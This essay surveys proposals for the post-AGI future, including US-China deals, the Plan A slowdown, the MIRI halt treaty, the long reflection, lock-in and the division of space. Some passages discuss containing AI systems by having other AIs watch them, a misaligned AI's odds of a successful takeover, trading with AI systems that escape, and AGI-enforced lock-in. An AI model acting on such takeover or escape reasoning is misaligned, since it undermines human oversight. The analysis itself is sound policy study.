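Individuals could make early deals too. Someone who would be content with a modest fortune could give up a possible claim to distant stars in exchange for a payment if those stars never go on sale. People could also trade over moral questions. Suppose Ava would be much more motivated to do good if she learned that moral facts exist, while Ben's motivation wouldn't change. They could agree that Ben will pay Ava if an AI they both trust concludes that such facts exist, and that Ava will pay Ben if it concludes that they don't.

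People might regret these deals for reasons besides losing the bet. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests that society could let people stake only a small part of their future claims, perhaps 10%, and cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

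Governments could also start with a deal that covers only the next 20 years or so. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a deadline gives both sides a reason to race for a stronger bargaining position before it arrives. The two sides could instead agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser successors to work out fair terms. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests this in the comments on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of the paper.

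Forethought likes the idea of a lasting division between two powers because people could compare the two systems and trade between them. Another commenter, OscarD, worries that two camps spreading through space might threaten each other, go to war or waste resources in a race to expand. OscarD would rather see the US and China build one superintelligence together. The AI could give some weight to each country's values, or the two governments could agree on how to teach it about morality and then let it reach its own conclusions. Each government might accept this because it thinks its own values are right and expects the AI to agree. The AI could also enforce the agreement.

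That would work only while both governments stayed confident. If early versions of the AI started to favour American ideas, China would want to withdraw, as would the United States if they favoured Chinese ones. A single superintelligence would also leave no outside power to correct its mistakes. A third commenter, MichaelDickens, thinks that governments willing to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe.

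### Plan A: a slower race to superintelligence

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released Plan A, a long scenario in which the US and China slow AI down together. *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but it would have arrived in 2030 without a deal. Greenblatt is one of the six authors, and the name matches the Plan A in his own list.

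The scenario assumes that the American government makes wise choices throughout, but it is meant to show China behaving as it really would. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains its main stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

In this scenario, several alarming incidents in the late 2020s convince American leaders that AI is moving too fast, but they fear that China would overtake them if they slowed down alone. The president proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it has similar fears and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from a tie. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the countries declare their computing hardware and stop training new models while they negotiate.

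Training then resumes under inspection and "total research transparency". Companies have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. But they keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret, because anyone who had them could remove the safeguards and might use the model to design a biological weapon. Each country builds its new data centres where the other could easily seize them, China in Canada and the US in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own computers to keep them from its rival.

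Under **shared ceilings**, existing companies train more capable models in monitored data centres from the early 2030s. Both governments limit how capable these models can be and raise the limit together. Everyone in the world can use the resulting AI. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but have almost no vote.

**The pause.** In the mid-2030s, the two governments stop raising the limit when AI is about as capable as the best human geniuses. The plan doesn't assume that these systems are aligned. It relies mainly on keeping them inside secure data centres, where AI from other companies and countries watches them. The authors think this could contain a genius but not a superintelligence. Billions of AI systems then work on alignment and on almost every other problem, such as curing diseases.

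AI also takes over most office work, so the American government pays every citizen a dividend. It starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. It rises this fast because the government ties it to the growing supply of computing power. As Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the payment helps the deal last, because the public might turn against an agreement under which people lost their jobs while a few firms got rich.

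Rapid growth could also upset the balance between the two powers. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American one would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. Under the plan, the countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the economic projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work with much less growth.

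In the scenario, researchers become very confident around 2040 that they have solved alignment. Governments then give AI systems final control over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power. The US president and China's leader still make everyday policy, but the AI systems would refuse to help either of them carry out a coup. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards, though Alexander thinks it could wait until 2100 if the AI systems need that long to make it safe.

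This last stage would be the hardest to reverse. If the researchers were wrong about alignment, people would hand power to misaligned systems after a decade of negotiation.

### Whether the two governments would sign

Plan A demands the most from the side that expects to win, which in its scenario is the United States, with a clear lead in 2029. Forethought calculates that an American government more than about 92% sure of winning would reject an even split. Plan A avoids this problem by assuming that the government is wise, and it predicts that the leading AI companies will oppose the deal.

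Fear of misaligned AI could lead even a country confident of winning the race to sign a deal. Suppose the US values resources linearly and has a 95% chance of beating China, but thinks a race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster for everyone. If controlling everything is worth 1, racing is worth 0.475 (0.95 × 0.5), while a deal that removes the danger and gives the US half of everything is worth 0.5.

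China might not feel it needs a deal either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical forum post, estimates that China is about eight months behind in AI models but notes that it leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. One of the AI 2040 authors, replying for the group, accepts that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but adds that the US would then have more. So the best time for an even deal is probably when neither side can tell who is winning. This fits Forethought's argument better than it fits a scenario with a clear American lead.

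The post also objects that Plan A gives the two governments no procedure for settling disputes. In one scene set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators don't. The president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and shout until both agree to a ban. Treaties usually set rules for settling such disputes, and without those rules a government might hesitate to put its economy within a rival's reach.

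The author replies that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and invites suggestions for a better one. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why cautious officials would sign. The lack of rules also makes Plan A less deliberate than it seems. Citizens could follow the debate because the research is public, but the decision would depend on which government could threaten the other more effectively.

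### How Plan A would share out space

In the epilogue of *AI 2040 Plan A*, after superintelligence arrives, everyone gets an equal claim to a part of the universe, which they can sell. About a tenth of cosmic resources go to people who behaved altruistically. A supplement also discusses releasing resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. Owners can do much as they like with their part, but some rules, including bans on slavery and torture, apply everywhere. In the comments, a co-author says that people should mostly leave hard questions, such as what counts as torture, to AI systems that are good enough at philosophy.

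*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that equal claims may not stay equal, because rich people could buy up galaxies with the wealth they had before AGI. The post agrees that a bigger mansion adds little to anyone's life, but resources could also keep people alive, and someone with 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. If people expected their present wealth to matter that much, they would have a strong reason to take risks now to get richer, and to oppose any safety rule that delayed their gains.

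The post suggests making it illegal to sell, lease or borrow against the claims. It also suggests allocating only the resources within 1,000 light years now and deciding on each further shell later, so that people could correct mistakes between rounds. The post still describes Plan A as better than at least 95% of realistic futures.

A commenter on the Plan A announcement doubts that most people would sell. If everyone owned part of the universe, all the money on Earth might buy out only a small minority. The dividend should also help, since people with $1.6 million a year wouldn't be as desperate as Russians were in the 1990s. They might still sell too cheaply if they didn't understand what they owned, so at least a waiting period seems sensible. A ban on sales would protect them better, but it would also stop people who really preferred something else. All of this assumes that property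 survives superintelligence, which *On Owning Galaxies* disputes.

### Proposals for a longer halt

The AI Futures Project also describes Plan S, a full shutdown of frontier AI development. The group is sympathetic to it but worries that even a well-run shutdown might collapse within a decade or so and lead to another dangerous race. A long shutdown would also give secret projects more time to build superintelligence.

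According to the scenario, Plan S is better if a deal would last and more capable AI would either help little with safety research or be too dangerous to use. Plan A is better if a deal would be fragile and the AI would be both helpful and safe. The difference can be small in practice, because in the version of Plan S that the scenario favours, countries stop for several years, work out how to continue safely, and then resume.

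Nate Soares of MIRI is less hopeful about research with AI assistants. He expects that people and AI systems working together on alignment would convince themselves of wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen. He doubts it would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

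MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty for a longer halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes delaying superintelligence until people can build it safely, which could take decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, since governments take strict measures against far smaller risks. The US and China would lead a coalition through an executive council, which could later admit other countries. A pause by the US alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else did.

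The treaty would limit how much computation a developer can use to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was trained with about four times the upper limit. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect, but people could keep using today's AI.

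Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean losing some of AI's benefits, giving up the American lead, hurting the industry and creating some risk of authoritarian control. They wanted to stop AI before it could automate AI research. AI already does a growing share of that work, so the treaty would now come late. They had warned that further advances could make it less effective.

A shutdown offers its supporters less than Plan A, which promises cures and a dividend. But Plan A builds up far more computing power, so the intelligence explosion could be much faster if the deal failed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to holding back a fire while filling the city with wood. A shutdown can have the same weakness. One commenter on Plan A notes that the shutdown in Plan S lets chip factories keep expanding slowly, and recommends shrinking them instead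 and banning research into more efficient chips.

The MIRI treaty also leaves open how to divide the benefits of superintelligence. That makes it easier to negotiate, because governments can agree to avoid a disaster without agreeing on who gets what. They would still have to decide that if the halt succeeded.

### Bargains between people and AI systems

A deal between the US and China depends on people controlling the AI. If they don't, they might have to negotiate with AI systems directly. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and misaligned AI would by default each have reason to disable the other first, even though the fight would badly harm both. Legal protection from cruelty, like that given to some animals, would hardly change this. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. The two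 sides could then make many small trades, which would be worth more to both than a war.

An AI might have reason to trade with people even if it could do every job better than they can. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers and that doesn't have enough chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of chip time spent looking for primes is worth $100 to the AI, and that a person would maintain its servers for $20 an hour. The AI should hire the person, even if a robot controlled by the chip would do the work faster. In return, it could offer something that is easy for it to produce but very valuable to people, such as a vaccine.

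But if the AI can build and run another chip and robot for $1 an hour, it has no reason to pay a person $20 an hour. Critics expect this to happen quickly because AI workers, unlike human ones, can multiply as fast as someone can build hardware. People would then have little to sell. A strong enough AI might also stop respecting people's property, and its legal rights would have given it time to gather resources. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade may eventually stop benefiting people, but they think it could last much longer than most people assume.

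As in a deal between states, people have the most leverage over a misaligned AI early on. An AI with a 10% chance of a successful takeover and square-root utility should accept any guaranteed share above 1%. With linear utility, it would want more than 10%. Once it was nearly certain to win, it would want nearly everything with either utility function. Plan A recommends preparing to trade with AI systems that escape or nearly escape, instead of treating them only as enemies. Trade is much more promising while people can still shut down most of the other systems.

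A bargain could also give people a limited but permanent share of the universe. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that this requires either human leverage or an AI that chooses to be generous, as well as some way to keep the agreement stable. Generosity may be more important, since leverage that lasts only ten years can't protect a permanent settlement.

### Dividing the universe by distance

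Another proposal would give nearby resources to people with ordinary human values and distant resources to people whose values put great weight on scale. Most people want a good life for themselves, their families and their communities, and might need only a tiny part of the universe for that. Some moral views imply that a million happy worlds are a million times as good as one. People who hold such views would care much less about where the worlds were.

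Suppose two equally large groups are dividing 1,000 galaxies, 10 of which are close to Earth. One group has ordinary values and cares only about the nearby galaxies, while the other wants as many galaxies as possible. If they split everything evenly, each gets 5 nearby galaxies and 495 distant ones. If the first group instead takes all 10 nearby galaxies and the second takes the remaining 990, the first gets twice as much of what it cares about and the second gets almost twice as many galaxies. This is a moral trade, an exchange between parties with different values that leaves each better off by its own values. People and AI systems could make a similar trade if the AI mainly wanted resources and didn't need the ones near Earth.

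The trade is less attractive if people with ordinary values want very long lives. If *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* is right that how long someone lives could depend on resources, ten galaxies might eventually seem too few. Many people also care about what happens far away, and they might refuse to give up distant galaxies unless the new owners promised never to torture anyone there.

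News of a broken promise could take millions of years to reach Earth. By then, the group with 990 galaxies might be strong enough to take the other ten. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes putting superintelligent surveillance on every spacecraft sent to colonise another star. The people who stayed near Earth would have to insist on this before the first spacecraft left, while both groups still needed each other's consent.

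## The view that permanent choices should wait for long deliberation

A treaty that divided the universe between two governments would reflect what their leaders valued when they signed it, and they could be badly wrong. Aristotle thought carefully about ethics and still defended slavery, and people today may have equally large moral blind spots. Under extended deliberation, society would postpone irreversible choices until people understood much better what they should want.

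### Safety first, then a long debate

The best-known version is the long reflection, which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord recommends three phases for humanity. The first is to reach existential security, where the risk of extinction, permanent collapse or permanent dystopia is low and stays low. People then take as long as they need to work out what is valuable. They act on the answer only after that, for example by settling other star systems.

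Keeping the risk low is harder than reducing it once. *What is existential security*, a forum post about the book, quotes Ord's calculation that humanity would last 100 centuries on average if the risk stayed at 1% per century. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. A society that wanted to think for thousands of years would therefore have to keep getting safer.

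Proposed lengths for the debate range from a few centuries to a million years. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces an interview in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he considers short because humanity might last for billions of years. Ten thousand years is to a billion years as seven hours is to an 80-year life, and most people spend longer than seven hours choosing a career.

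Someone who thinks for a day before choosing a career also gets to enjoy the career, but most people who took part in a long deliberation would die before it ended. Stocker points out in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that 500 generations would have to make sacrifices for people further from them in time than the pyramid builders are from us. They might be more willing if they lived long enough to see the end, but whether to extend life that much is one of the questions the deliberation is supposed to settle.

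### Viatopia

MacAskill, who now works at Forethought, has since proposed a more general idea in its *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a stage at which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, and the long reflection would be one kind. People can recognise that such a stage would help them even if they don't yet know which future to aim for.

MacAskill's provisional list of conditions starts with those that would help a society pursue whatever goals it chose. The society would be rich and technologically advanced, and would face very little risk of catastrophe. Its members could trade with one another and avoid wars and other wasteful contests. He calls these conditions societal primary goods, after the philosopher John Rawls's term "primary goods" for things like health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want.

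The remaining conditions would help the society choose well. Many different futures have to stay possible. People need the ability and motivation to reflect on their values, better arguments have to win out over time, and decision procedures have to help people get what they value. These arrangements also have to be hard for anyone to overturn.

MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, describing an ideal society and aiming for it. Ideal societies from Plato's *Republic* onwards have tended to look terrible to later readers. He also contrasts it with fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, which the futurist Kevin Kelly called "protopianism" and the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". That approach has a better record, but an intelligence explosion would bring many huge problems at once. Someone who only fixes urgent problems has no way to decide whether to speed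 up AI to cure diseases or slow it down so people can make wiser decisions.

The conditions can conflict, since any structure that nobody can overturn rules out some futures. In an interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill compares viatopia to the convention that wrote the US Constitution. The idea is to fix a process that leaves room for experiments, rather than a particular outcome. But a process can keep the future open for the people who design it while closing it for others. Americans have amended the Constitution many times, but it also protected the slave trade for 20 years, and it took a civil war to end slavery.

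A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubts that there is any "we" who could hold such a discussion, arguing that if humanity could talk productively about where it wanted to go, it would have done so already. This argument is hasty, because MacAskill's list describes conditions that don't exist yet. But the essay doesn't explain who would create them.

### Handing the deliberation to an AI

People might not need thousands of years of deliberation if an AI could predict what they would conclude. Yudkowsky proposed this in 2004 and called it coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

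*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes the design as cautious. The AI would need strong agreement to act, but less agreement to block something that people would predictably regret. For example, it could end a painful disease if nearly everyone, after thinking longer, would want that and hardly anyone would object. It would leave other galaxies alone if people would still disagree strongly about whether to settle them. If it found no agreement at all, it would stop in a way that everyone could see, instead of forcing an answer. Yudkowsky also suggested a "Last Judge" who could veto the result.

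Even when it worked, the AI's job would be to start a transition to whatever humanity wanted next, rather than to impose a final answer. Humanity might want a different system altogether.

Nobody could easily check the AI's prediction of what people would want after centuries of thought, because nobody has done that thinking. The programmers would also have to decide whose wishes count. Including only people now alive could produce a very different future from including animals or digital minds. Those few programmers would have enormous influence, even if the AI referred most later decisions back to humanity.

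A less centralized version would give each person an AI that predicted that person's considered wishes and bargained with everyone else's AI. This would spread power more widely. But if everyone made the same mistake, such as accepting slavery, the system would have no way to catch it, and the AIs might bargain efficiently over slaves.

In one of the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill says it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He would have the systems offer arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people made the judgements. People could then hand over decisions gradually, possibly over a very long time. This would rate higher for deliberateness than Yudkowsky's proposal, because the people affected would do some of the deliberating. A long reflection might also end with a decision to build Yudkowsky's AI.

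### Becoming safe may already settle too much

Stocker's main objection is that humanity could make the choices it meant to reflect on while it was still making itself safe. Removing the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and either would largely decide who held power during the debate. MacAskill also thought people might enhance their own intelligence before the reflection began, but whether to change human nature in that way is another question for the debate.

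*Long reflection is crazy bad idea* quotes a passage in which Ord guesses that a bare minimum of binding international rules would work best, enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He worries that a single world state could become totalitarian or make bad values permanent. Existing nuclear treaties, which are limited in this way, have helped keep the number of nuclear powers small without a world government, but they have not come close to removing the danger of nuclear war.

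Advanced AI makes the objection harder to answer, because a plan for safety can include a step that is hard to reverse, as Plan A does in its last stage. Postponing every big decision until after safety is achieved therefore looks unrealistic. Society could still prefer the safety measures that are easiest to undo and postpone other big decisions where it can.

Survival also doesn't guarantee that anyone will reflect. Lukas Gloor, another writer in MichaelA's collection, notes that if careful, open-minded people end up in charge, they will avoid most terrible futures anyway, but he expects most future suffering to come from events that slip out of control before such people can influence them. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering therefore can't just keep humanity alive and leave the moral questions to wiser descendants.

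### Who would enforce the waiting, and who would end it

Some people would gain by not waiting. In an invented example, ten powers agree not to settle space until the debate is over. If all ten wait, each expects an outcome worth 100. A power that launches early secures 60, and a power that waits while another launches gets 10.

If each of the other nine is 95% likely to wait, there is a 63% chance that they all will, and waiting is worth about 67, which is more than launching. If each is only 90% likely to wait, that chance falls to 39% and the value of waiting falls to about 45, so launching is better. A small loss of trust is therefore enough to end the debate, even though all ten would still like it to continue.

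Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone back. In the example, though, good evidence that the others weren't preparing to launch might be enough to hold a power back. Force would be necessary if the first to launch could take nearly everything, because then a power would want to break the agreement even if it trusted the others to keep it.

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Hanson (2021) thinks enforcement would have to reach much further than rockets. He argues that irreversible change is common because many small choices push in the same direction and soon become too expensive to reverse. For example, nobody decided that most American suburbs should depend on cars, but rebuilding them now would be very expensive. Hanson believes that preventing all such change for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one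 that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics.

Ord could reply that he asks for caution only about bold steps that might permanently settle large parts of humanity's future, so people could go on rebuilding their cities. That answers much of the objection, but someone would have to decide which steps count as bold and permanent. Gradual disempowerment would be especially hard to forbid, since it consists of small steps that each look harmless.

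Ending the debate could be as difficult as protecting it. Hanson expects that after centuries in which little in society changed except its arguments, many people would see such a world as proper and even ideal. If ending the debate required a strong consensus, a small group could block that forever. A majority vote would prevent this but might end the debate too soon. A fixed date would give rivals time to prepare for a race. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, deciding when the reflection is finished might take institutions that nobody knows how to build.

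Another reader of Forethought's newsletter would be happy if the debate never ended. On this view, society should always treat its views on how people ought to live as provisional. It could still act as long as it could change course later, but it would have to give up any project that required a permanent commitment, however good the project looked.

A short wait would be much easier to enforce, and Stocker considers whether a computer could shorten it by doing the thinking. By one estimate, all the mental computation in human history comes to about 10³⁶ operations. A computer the size of a planet could do a million times that many every second (10⁴²). But someone would have to build it first, and rivals could make irreversible choices in the meantime. Speed would also help only if moral philosophy is a kind of calculation, which Stocker doubts.

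MacAskill also told Wiblin that people with total power are less likely to reflect on their values, so an enforcer with no equals could ruin the debate even while protecting it. Several powers that checked one another would be better for the debate but worse at enforcing the rules.

### Whether the debate could stay honest

A commenter on Hanson's post warns that the ideas that spread best could crowd out true ones. Companies lose money when they misjudge their customers, and generals lose battles when they misjudge the enemy. A society that did little but debate would get fewer corrections of this kind. People might adopt a view because it was pleasant to hold, or because rejecting it would cost them friends and jobs. This could happen without anyone lying, if people simply stopped thinking about questions likely to get them into trouble.

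Debaters might also defend whatever made their own comfort possible. Aristotle lived in a society that relied on slaves. Stocker imagines a long reflection that became possible only because people had created and destroyed trillions of AI minds. Its philosophers would have a strong motive to conclude that those minds didn't matter.

Communities could reduce this problem by trying out different ways of life and letting people move between them. Someone who leaves a community provides evidence about it without having to win an argument. This evidence is imperfect because people also move to richer communities, and a community might be rich because it exploits another.

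Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has suggested that a long reflection might take thousands or millions of years, worries that competition would derail philosophical progress. This is plausible partly because developers can train AI on problems with checkable answers, such as proofs and working code, but nobody has a similar test for moral philosophy. AI might therefore speed up weapons research far more than it speeds up ethics. Competing groups would also have reason to use AI to persuade people rather than inform them, and a group that stopped to consider whether its values were right could fall behind. Dai's worry applies most to the years before rules against such competition are in force.

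Even honest debate might not produce agreement. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that good things can be incompatible. Athens gave many citizens a say in politics and left them fairly free, while Sparta demanded discipline and military service from a small group of citizens. A city couldn't fully have both Athenian freedom and Spartan discipline, and perhaps no amount of thought would show that one was better.

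Since at least 2018, MacAskill has allowed that some moral disagreements might never go away. In that case, he suggests, part of civilization could pursue art and ordinary human flourishing while another part pursued pure bliss. Even if reflection didn't make moral views converge, a debate that cleared up factual mistakes would improve such a compromise, because each group would know more about what it was asking for.

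### How a choice could become permanent

Waiting makes sense only if what people do now could last. Rulers have long tried to make their values permanent, but later events have usually undone their efforts. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, argues that the main causes of this constant change may soon disappear.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if people could not predict its long-run form before then, but only a much smaller range of outcomes remains likely afterwards. This is broader than the usual sense because things can keep changing after lock-in. For example, if either the US or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change many times, yet the long-run future could still depend on which country it was.

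The mechanism that Finnveden and his co-authors describe would let a dominant power keep a constitution in force indefinitely. Forethought summarizes it in four steps:

1. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It lets the AGI run the country, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
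4. It reloads the original from time to time to check whether the systems now in charge have drifted from their goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify that the other's military AI was loyal to it. The method would also preserve mistakes. If the constitution's writers had overlooked something or trained the AGI to misunderstand a clause, the original copy would repeat the error every time.

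Many rulers' attempts at control have ended with their deaths. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Elizabeth I succeeded her and outlawed the Mass within a few years. With advanced medicine, a ruler might never have to hand power to a successor. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him, and then filling the government, army and police with copies.

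Rulers who did die could design the next generation. Most new minds would probably be AI systems, and their makers could choose the systems' goals. Parents might eventually be able to do something similar with their children. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on citizens who were certain to be loyal. Ordinary people with good intentions could also cause lock-in. If moral progress depends on young people rejecting some of their parents' beliefs, parents could stop it by designing children to share their morals.

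People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer could choose to become unable to doubt, and a party member could do the same to prove loyalty. Communities might pressure everyone to become incapable of holding opinions that most people found disgusting.

These tools would work better in a world with fewer surprises. New technology would stop upsetting the existing order once people had invented nearly everything they could. AI forecasts would help rulers avoid mistakes and prepare for disasters. A single global power would have no foreign rivals to interfere with it. Several powers could also last indefinitely if defence were so much easier than attack that none could conquer another.

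A government could acquire all this gradually. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to become secure for the next 20, then use those 20 to become secure for the next 40. Ten such stages would cover more than 10,000 years. But the risk of failure has to fall from one stage to the next. If the leaders had a 90% chance of getting through each stage, they would have only about a 35% chance of getting through all ten. Existential security is so demanding for the same reason.

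MacAskill guesses that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty, measured as expected variance, about how good the future will be. Most of that would come from something other than extinction or AI taking power. The claim that people will try to settle the future permanently is easier to defend. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Few leaders who wanted to eliminate a rival belief would turn down a more reliable method.

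Supporters of a long reflection could use some of the same mechanisms. An AGI could enforce a constitution that banned permanent decisions and protected free debate, which would deal with much of the enforcement problem. But the drafters would have to write the rules for ending the debate before they had learned anything from it.

### Which decisions can wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives five reasons why people can't always leave hard questions until they have wise and trustworthy AI advisers, even if they expect to have them within a few years. Some problems arrive early, and so do some deadlines for acting on opportunities. Early decisions can set precedents, and some solutions take a long time to put in place. People may also lose the veil of ignorance, Rawls's term for not knowing which position in society will be yours when you choose its rules.

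Claims to resources in space are a good test of this view because they seem like a matter for the distant future. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever takes them first might keep them permanently.

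An AI might be able to design such spacecraft before anyone trusted it to advise on who should own the stars. Its owners could then launch them without answering that moral question.

Almost nothing could catch a spacecraft travelling at nearly the speed of light, so safeguards such as surveillance on every probe would have to be in place before launch.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory in space, but since 2015 American law has let companies own what they extract there. If companies spent decades mining asteroids under that law, they could argue that it should apply to whole star systems. Governments could more easily set limits on ownership before anyone had invested money in something those limits would prohibit.

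Human institutions don't speed up just because technology does. Governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982, and it came into force only in 1994. A similar process for space could take several times as long as an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends starting work now on the legal framework for property in space.

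A fair division would be harder to agree on once the veil of ignorance was gone and rivals knew who was ahead. A power that had already built the best spacecraft, for example, would lose by accepting equal shares. Some deals between rivals have to be made early for the same reason.

Every obvious way to divide space favours some groups over others. If whoever reached a resource first could keep it, the powers with the most advanced spacecraft would own nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. MacAskill once suggested giving each of ten billion people an equal share, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade. That is fairer to people alive at the time, but it gives nothing to people born later or to AI systems that might deserve a share. If owners had strong defences, any of these mistakes could last as long as the stars.

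Governments could agree early on who may launch spacecraft to other stars, and leave the question of who owns those stars until much later. A temporary ban on launches would keep every way of dividing the stars possible, and governments could lift it in a day. The delay would waste few resources if MacAskill is right that even a million years is short on this scale. Decisions about what people should do with distant galaxies, such as whether to fill them with happy lives or leave them empty, could wait longest.

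Other decisions are harder to split in this way. If a society postponed treatments for ageing until it had settled whether people should live for thousands of years, it would be making a permanent decision for everyone who died in the meantime. Philosophers may also not agree on which AI systems can suffer until long after companies have created some that can. Lawmakers would need some rule from the start for how to treat those systems, even if they expected to replace it.

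## Can one power pull decisively ahead?

A ban on launching spacecraft to other stars, or a treaty to slow AI down or share its benefits, would hold only while no power was strong enough to ignore it. People who expect one power to dominate and people who expect lasting competition disagree mainly about whether anyone could become that much stronger than everyone else.

Both sides usually accept that somebody will have the best AI first, but they disagree about what happens to the lead afterwards. A RAND report describes the two positions. In the first, rivals invest, copy and eventually catch up, as they have with earlier technologies, and the main uncertainty is how long they take. In the second, AGI is different enough that the leader might stay ahead permanently if its AI sped up its own research, its economy outgrew all the others, or it developed weapons that nobody could resist.

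### Faster AI research

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B when AI doubles A's pace but not B's. Over the next year, A makes 24 months of progress, measured at the old pace, and B makes 12, so A's lead grows from three months to 15. If AI doubles B's pace as well, A's lead is still three months of work at the old pace, but B can now do that work in six weeks. The same technology can produce a runaway leader or a closer race, depending on whether rivals have it too.

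The best evidence of such a speed-up is the assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the company's scores on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

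Doubling the pace of progress probably takes far more than twice as much research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. If each used to provide half the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, so in Cotra's simple model their work has to speed up nine times, the square of three. Since the easy discoveries also run out sooner, Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

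This arithmetic is fairly encouraging for followers. On the same assumptions, and leaving aside that discoveries get harder, a rival whose AI made its researchers five times as fast would progress at 1.6 times the old pace, and a leader with a tenfold boost at 2.1 times. But Cotra also thinks the boost could grow quickly as the models improve, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, in which case a lead of a few months might be enough to pull decisively ahead.

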